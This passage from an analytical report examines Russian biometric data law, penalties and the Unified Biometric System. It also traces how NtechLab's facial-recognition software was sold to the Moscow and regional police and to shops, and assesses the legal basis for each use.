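It is harder to protect people from access by the police and security services. Under Article 11 and the Police Act, these agencies can obtain personal data without consent, so people who enrol to pay metro fares cannot be sure that the state will use their faces only for that purpose. Mitianov argues that fighting crime, terrorism and sabotage justifies giving priority to the state's interests. But his argument does not address the European Court of Human Rights' concern in Glukhin's case that Russian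 law set no clear limits on police searches.

The Interior Ministry plans its own central database of Russians' and foreigners' biometrics, in addition to the Unified Biometric System, according to Profil's *Interior Ministry describes the creation of a single bank of biometric data*. Olifirenko, a data protection specialist, says a separate law, 123-FZ, permits the transfer of face images and voice recordings to a central state platform without consent. People have the right to delete their data from the Unified Biometric System, but doing so does not by itself remove copies held elsewhere.

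### Penalties

Biometric Update reported that when the Duma approved the 2022 law, its speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, asked committees to propose penalties for leaks and forced collection. Fines first rose a year later, when Federal Law No. 589-FZ of 12 December 2023 set a fine of 300,000 to 700,000 roubles for companies that process personal data without a required written consent. The law also introduced a fine of 500,000 to 1 million roubles for companies that break the rules on placing data in the Unified Biometric System.

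Federal Law No. 420-FZ of 30 November 2024 raised the penalties for leaks much further. Since 30 May 2025, a company that leaks biometric data has faced a fine of 15 to 20 million roubles, and a repeated leak can cost it a percentage of its annual revenue.

Russia publishes no separate statistics on the misuse of biometrics, so it is difficult to tell how often anyone is penalised for it. Karpushina reports that the authorities considered 1,086 administrative cases about personal data of all kinds in 2024, up from 617 in 2022. Roskomnadzor received 68,748 complaints about misuse of personal data in 2024. Many complaints may have been unfounded, but the difference between the number of complaints and the number of cases suggests that the risk of a fine was low.

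### The system in 2026

By October 2026 the Unified Biometric System held data on 55 million people, who had made 450 million transactions, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta. These include transport fares, scooter rentals and remote orders of energy drinks as well as face payments in shops. That is about eight transactions per person since the system began. Many people in the database may rarely use it, and some may be there only because their banks transferred their data.

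Use of the system has spread well beyond banking. A booklet about it from the hotel company Cosmos Group lists metro payments in five cities, entry to airport lounges and opening a business online. About 200,000 parcel collection points can check a customer's age by face through the messenger MAX. Some uses remain small, such as energy drink orders, which number just over 15,000.

Foreigners have less protection when the state collects their biometrics for migration control. Article 11 now allows this without consent, and the 2022 law does not cover migration records. A foreigner can refuse to use the Unified Biometric System to pay in a shop, but this right to refuse does not extend to compulsory migration checks.

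The government wants to extend the system further. In June 2026 the Ministry of Digital Development drafted a decree to widen the use of biometrics for remote financial services and qualified electronic signatures, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Use of biometrics in online financial services to expand* (2026). In September Putin ordered officials to consider using the system and MAX for cashless fares on public transport, according to RIA Novosti's *Putin orders review of biometrics for transport payments* (2026).

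The Transport Ministry plans to bring biometric boarding to more airports and to high-speed trains, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Transport Ministry intends to scale up biometric boarding* (2026). Russian Railways expects to extend it on long-distance trains in 2027, according to RT's *Russian Railways to expand biometric boarding in 2027* (2026). Under the current law, passengers who decline biometric boarding must have another way to board.

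## What NtechLab could sell to the state and to private clients

NtechLab was already working for the state in 2016, a year after its founding, though its best-known product at the time was a service for the general public. Its work for the state therefore began before the 2022 biometrics law, which restricts businesses but leaves most police searches alone.

### FindFace and the VK photographs

FindFace, launched on 18 February 2016, let anyone upload a stranger's photograph and find that person's profile on VK, Russia's most popular social network. *The end of privacy* (Turovsky, 2016) reports that Maxim Perlin, who worked in advertising, proposed the service and paid NtechLab an annual fee to use its algorithm. Perlin's team built the app and website, and NtechLab provided the search engine. The software described each face with about 80 numbers and compared the uploaded face with those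 it had indexed from VK. Perlin said that the app could identify about 70% of VK users and that people had downloaded it more than 1.3 million times by the end of June.

On this account, Perlin's team chose the purpose and was therefore the operator, while NtechLab was at most its contractor. But Riddle Russia's *Biometrics as a Kremlin tool* describes FindFace as NtechLab's own service, launched to show what the algorithm could do. If that is right, NtechLab had the operator's duties.

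The legal basis was doubtful either way. In Meduza's *FindFace, Lose Hope* (2016), Damir Gainutdinov of the human rights group Agora said that FindFace was processing personal data, but that VK users had consented through the site's user agreement. That might be enough for ordinary personal data, but FindFace existed to identify people, which brings in Article 11's requirement for written consent with identity document details. Registering on a social network does not give that consent, and the stranger in the uploaded photograph might not have a VK account. FindFace also charged people 459 roubles a month to hide their profiles from its searches, although Gainutdinov pointed out that the law let them demand deletion.

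People on an anonymous forum soon used FindFace to identify women who had appeared in pornography and harass them and their families. The service's representatives said they had received dozens of complaints about misuse and could not fully prevent it by technical means, according to EWDN's *Award-winning Russian face recognition technology used to harass young women*.

Gainutdinov could not find NtechLab on Roskomnadzor's website and thought this gave the regulator grounds for a fine, but Roskomnadzor does not appear to have imposed one or taken any other action. Public access to FindFace ended in autumn 2018 because its creators wanted to concentrate on corporate products, according to Meduza's *Creeped out by Facebook's algorithms* (2019). Riddle Russia adds that the service had come to threaten NtechLab's reputation. Neither account mentions pressure from the regulator.

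A similar site called SearchFace appeared in 2019. VK threatened legal action, alleging that the site had collected its data without consent and against VK's rules, and SearchFace stopped linking to people's profiles, according to Biometric Update's *Site using facial recognition to match photos from Russian social media network*. That allegation is hard to reconcile with the idea that VK's user agreement had supplied the consent FindFace needed.

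### The Moscow network

In May 2016, while FindFace was still open to the public, NtechLab agreed to test its software on Moscow's cameras. The city had more than 100,000 of them, mostly in the stairwells of apartment blocks. By September 2017 it had connected over 3,000 cameras to facial recognition, according to OVD-Info. Sergey Chemezov, head of the state defence conglomerate Rostec, later said about 500 cameras using NtechLab's FindFace Security had helped police detain about 180 people during the 2018 football World Cup.

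Moscow's live system of January 2020 covered up to 175,000 cameras. The contract documents gave an initial price of 200 million roubles (about $3.1 million) for NtechLab's work, while the city allocated 3.3 billion roubles to hardware, according to Biometric Update's *Moscow launches live facial biometrics surveillance network NtechLab CEO calls world's largest*. The final price is unknown, but at the initial price the software would have cost about 6% as much as the hardware, or about 1,100 roubles per camera. The city also bought temporary licences for algorithms from two rivals, VisionLabs and Tevian.

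NtechLab's client was the Moscow IT Department, which may well be a joint operator with the police. The legal basis for their searches is mainly Article 11's exceptions for operational-search activities and, in the metro, for transport security.

An NtechLab representative stressed that only law enforcement officers make the final identification, which fits the company's position as a supplier with no list of its own. Article 11 still covers the search, because its purpose is to establish identity, whoever confirms the match. The officers' role could matter more under the 2022 law, which excludes some recognition that involves an official.

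It is unclear how much protection the officer's check gives. OVD-Info found a police report in which the system put the similarity at 77.87% for a protester wearing a medical mask. Ekaterina Abashina, a lawyer at Roskomsvoboda, said no rule sets the percentage police need before they act against someone. In another case, an anti-extremism police officer testified that the Moscow IT Department had sent footage of an April 2021 rally with a list of potential protesters. OVD-Info could not find out whose idea the list was. If the department compiled it, the department did what the court in Popova's first case had said it could not do. Nothing shows that NtechLab's algorithm, rather than a rival's, produced these matches.

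### From Tyumen to Tuva

NtechLab entered the Siberian city of Tyumen in 2019 through Netris, a subsidiary of Rostelecom. Its software ran on 250 video streams and could alert police within two seconds when someone on a watch list appeared, according to Biometric Update's *NtechLab to provide facial recognition for smart cities through Rostelecom subsidiary partnership*. Regional Interior Ministry officials were the main users, so they were probably the operator of the searches, relying on the exception for operational-search activities as their legal ground.

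Some of the system's claimed benefits do not fit that ground. The regional information department said the cameras had reduced administrative offences by 62%, but the exception does not allow searches for people suspected of such offences. The partners also suggested using the software to measure passenger flow and satisfaction on public transport. This would be a new purpose, and the police exceptions would not cover it if the system identified passengers.

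By autumn 2026 NtechLab's software was working in several more regions. ComNews' *NtechLab's artificial intelligence helped find more than 8,000 criminals in Novosibirsk region* (2026) describes the largest of three recent examples. CNews' *NtechLab's neural network will make the streets and parks of Tuva safer* (2026) covers the one in Kyzyl, the capital of Tuva, and CNews' *Russian NtechLab neural networks will strengthen security in Kuban* (2026) covers the one in the southern town of Ust-Labinsk.

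| Place | Cameras | Whom or what the software looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Novosibirsk region | 5,000 | Wanted people and missing children |
| Kyzyl, Tuva | More than 140, only some with facial recognition | Wanted people and missing people |
| Ust-Labinsk, Krasnodar region | More than 120 | People "of interest" to law enforcement, wanted cars and cars seen at crime scenes |

The systems in Novosibirsk and Kyzyl belong to "Safe City", a federal programme that regions began to introduce in 2015 and 2016. Regional authorities run the cameras and the police act on the matches, so they probably share the operator's role, as in Moscow. The exception for operational-search activities covers people wanted for crimes, but it does not clearly cover everyone "of interest" to the police in Ust-Labinsk, which could include protesters or witnesses.

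Relatives of missing children in Novosibirsk region can give the police a photograph, and the facial recognition system has helped find more than 260 children since April 2025. The operational-search law covers searches for missing people as well as suspects. The relatives' consent would not be enough on its own, because the software also has to scan everyone else in the street.

Sergei Tsukar, the region's digital development minister, said the cameras had helped police detain almost 3,000 people in 2025, three times as many as in 2024, and about 4,000 in the first ten months of 2026. He gave no figure for people stopped by mistake. All three reports put the software's accuracy at more than 99.9% without explaining what this measures. If it meant the software wrongly flagged one passer-by in a thousand, a crowd of 100,000 would produce 100 false alarms.

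RKS Global, an anonymous research group, concluded in 2024 that no federal law expressly regulates the state's use of facial recognition and that the authorities rely on exemptions in other laws, according to Biometric Update's *Researchers spotlight Russia's opaque facial recognition surveillance system*. A region can therefore buy NtechLab's software without new legislation.

### Shops and shopping centres

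In October 2016 NtechLab offered a recognition service called FindFace.Pro to shopping centres, concert halls and casinos, according to Biometric Update's *NTechlab launches facial recognition as a service for businesses*. In March 2019 it made Watcom, a Russian company that analyses visitor flows in shops, a distributor of its products.

The partners offered shop owners data on customers' age, gender and emotions, and software that could record staff attendance and watch for unwanted visitors, according to Biometric Update's *NtechLab facial recognition tech being deployed for retail client flow analytics*. The shop or shopping centre would normally be the operator. Estimating a customer's age does not require identifying the customer, so the ordinary rules of the personal data law would apply. Recognising employees requires their written consent. Recognising unwanted visitors would also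 require their written consent, which shops are unlikely to get. It is unclear how many of Watcom's clients bought that function.

Under today's rules, a single camera above a shop's entrance can fall into three different legal positions.

If the shop only counts visitors, the software detects each person who enters and adds one to a total. The shop is not trying to identify anyone, so neither Article 11 nor the 2022 law applies. Denuo gives visitor counts as an example of video that is not biometric. It advises businesses to record their purpose in internal documents, state there that they do not use biometric identification, and put up visible signs. Counting unique visitors is riskier because the software must recognise people who return. The shop may never learn their names, but it would if it linked their faces to loyalty cards. NtechLab's co-founder Artem Kukharenko predicted something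 similar in 2016, saying that staff would know what a customer had bought last time as soon as the customer walked in.

Suppose a shop guard keeps a photograph of a suspected thief beside the monitor and watches for him. Article 11 applies because the guard wants to recognise a particular person, even though he uses only his eyes. The 2022 law does not apply, because nothing is automated. If the shop does not know the man's name, it could argue that it is not establishing his identity. If a court rejected that argument, the shop would need his written consent.

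If the software compares every customer's face with those of suspected thieves, both laws apply. The shop needs written consent from the suspects, and arguably from every customer it scans. It also cannot keep its own database of suspects' faces, because the 2022 law allows automated identification only through the Unified Biometric System. The law's exemptions for public purposes do not cover a shop protecting its stock.

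Even if a guard confirmed each match, the shop would still need consent under Article 11. On the most generous reading, his involvement would only take the system outside the 2022 law. The police can leave the final identification to an officer and rely on an exception from consent, but no exception covers a shop. The shop can give its recording to the police, who may search it by face if the theft is a crime.

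The shop is therefore in breach even without automation if the guard searches by eye without consent. Automatic matching is riskier for the shop in practice, because it affects every customer and leaves a database for an inspector to find.

### What NtechLab's managers said about regulation

NtechLab's managers accepted regulation in general but did not think facial recognition deserved special suspicion. "We have to regulate how to use it in the future," chief executive Mikhail Ivanov said in 2017, according to Biometric Update's *NTechLab facial recognition solution finds applications in retail, public safety*. His successor, Alexey Minin, called the debate "overheated" in December 2019, in Biometric Update's *From big data to video biometrics*. He argued that smartphones reveal more about people than cameras do and are less strictly regulated, and that a camera system cannot identify anyone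 without an existing database of faces. This is true, but states already hold such databases. OVD-Info found that Russian police compared protesters' faces with passport photographs.

A month later Minin complained that companies such as Clearview AI, an American firm that searches photographs collected from the internet, were harming the industry's reputation by not caring about privacy. FindFace had searched VK photographs in much the same way.

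Kukharenko said in 2020 that NtechLab dealt with data protection laws by relying on local partners to follow each country's rules and by letting clients run the software on their own servers without an internet connection, according to Biometric Update's *Focus face biometrics work on solving real-world problems, NtechLab Co-founder urges*. In Russia, this arrangement leaves the client responsible for complying with those laws.

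NtechLab also had a product that recognised silhouettes instead of faces. Minin said that businesses could use it to count unique visitors, and he did not regard silhouettes as biometric data under European law. The 2022 law covers only faces and voices, so it does not apply to silhouettes. Moscow's police began using the technology in 2020 to follow suspects from camera to camera. But the purpose still matters under Article 11, so a shop that used silhouettes to follow a known thief would have the same trouble with consent as one that used his face.

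NtechLab developed silhouette recognition before the 2022 law, so it was not a response to the law. There is no sign that the company has obtained accreditation under the law or redesigned a product to comply with it. It may not need accreditation, because the law requires it of whoever authenticates people, not of a firm that only licenses software. VisionLabs has been more visible in civilian biometrics, and was the key contractor for face payment in the Moscow metro, according to Riddle Russia.

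### Enforcement against private users

There are few known cases of enforcement against private companies over facial recognition. According to Zyubanov and colleagues, Roskomnadzor said at a webinar in July 2023 that people had complained about fitness clubs and swimming pools that required biometric data for entry. The regulator held that these businesses must offer another way in. But its inspections were still restricted, and it relied largely on monitoring companies without contacting them.

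The consumer protection law also bars shops from refusing customers who will not provide personal data, unless legislation requires the data or the contract depends on it. This helps customers who are asked for a face scan, but not those who are scanned without being asked.

No decision appears to have punished a shop for matching customers' faces against a list of thieves, which might mean that few shops do it or that customers rarely find out. Courts have mostly dealt with other situations. Denuo reports that in November 2017 a commercial court in north-west Russia treated a photograph used for access control as biometric data, and that the Supreme Court upheld the decision in March 2018. The Ryazan case of 2026 concerned a website's check for a live person. A developer told OVD-Info that acquaintances of his had built retail systems that tracked what people bought and where they went,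 so at least some private tracking happened before the 2022 law.

### Did the law push NtechLab towards the state?

The published revenue figures stop too early to compare NtechLab's sales to state and private clients before and after December 2022. Biometric Update's *Biometrics adoption pushes NtechLab onto Russia's fastest-growing companies list* reports that revenue grew by nearly 1,500% from 2017 to 2020, but gives no breakdown by client. NtechLab also sold only through partners, about 110 of them by the end of 2019, so its direct customers would not show how much of its software ended up with the state.

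The timing is evidence that the law was not the main cause, because parliament passed it after NtechLab's Moscow test in 2016, its World Cup work in 2018 and the citywide system in 2020. The law also came after August 2021, when Moscow invited bids to upgrade the system that gives police access to its images and footage, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia: Broad Facial Recognition Use Undermines Rights*.

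State investors also backed NtechLab early. Rostec, a state corporation, had invested by the time FindFace closed. The Russian Direct Investment Fund and Mubadala, which are Russian and Emirati state funds, together put in more than 1 billion roubles, according to EWDN. Soon after the 2022 law, Riddle Russia listed the main shareholders as Rostec, the Russian fund and a fund belonging to the businessman Ruben Vardanian. Rostec's current stake is unclear, and ComNews now calls NtechLab Rostec's "technology partner". State owners may have steered the company towards state contracts, or they may equally have invested because it was already winning them.

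The war in Ukraine is another possible explanation. In 2019 up to 70% of NtechLab's revenue came from abroad, with Latin America its largest market and the Middle East its second. Russia invaded in February 2022, ten months before the biometrics law. The Western sanctions that followed probably made foreign business harder, which would have given the company a reason to look for work at home. It is unclear how much of the foreign revenue it kept. The founders, Kukharenko and Alexander Kabakov, left after the invasion, citing disagreements with managers and investors.

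State demand was also growing. By 2024 the authorities had earmarked $129.6 million for a national system to store and process surveillance video, although RKS Global's report warned that this might not be enough. The terrorist attack on Moscow's Crocus City Hall in March 2024 strengthened the security case for facial recognition.

NtechLab may still have lost some private business because of the law. In 2020 the company was running pilots with several large banks in Russia and elsewhere. At the end of 2022, Russia's banks kept more than 90% of the biometric data they had collected in their own databases, partly because each request to the Unified Biometric System cost 200 roubles, according to Riddle Russia. The law stopped banks from keeping the data this way, but there is no evidence that NtechLab lost a particular bank or shop as a result.

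The spread of NtechLab's regional systems after 2022 only coincided with the law. Police in Novosibirsk did not need the law to search for people wanted for crimes, because Article 11 already made an exception for operational-search activities.
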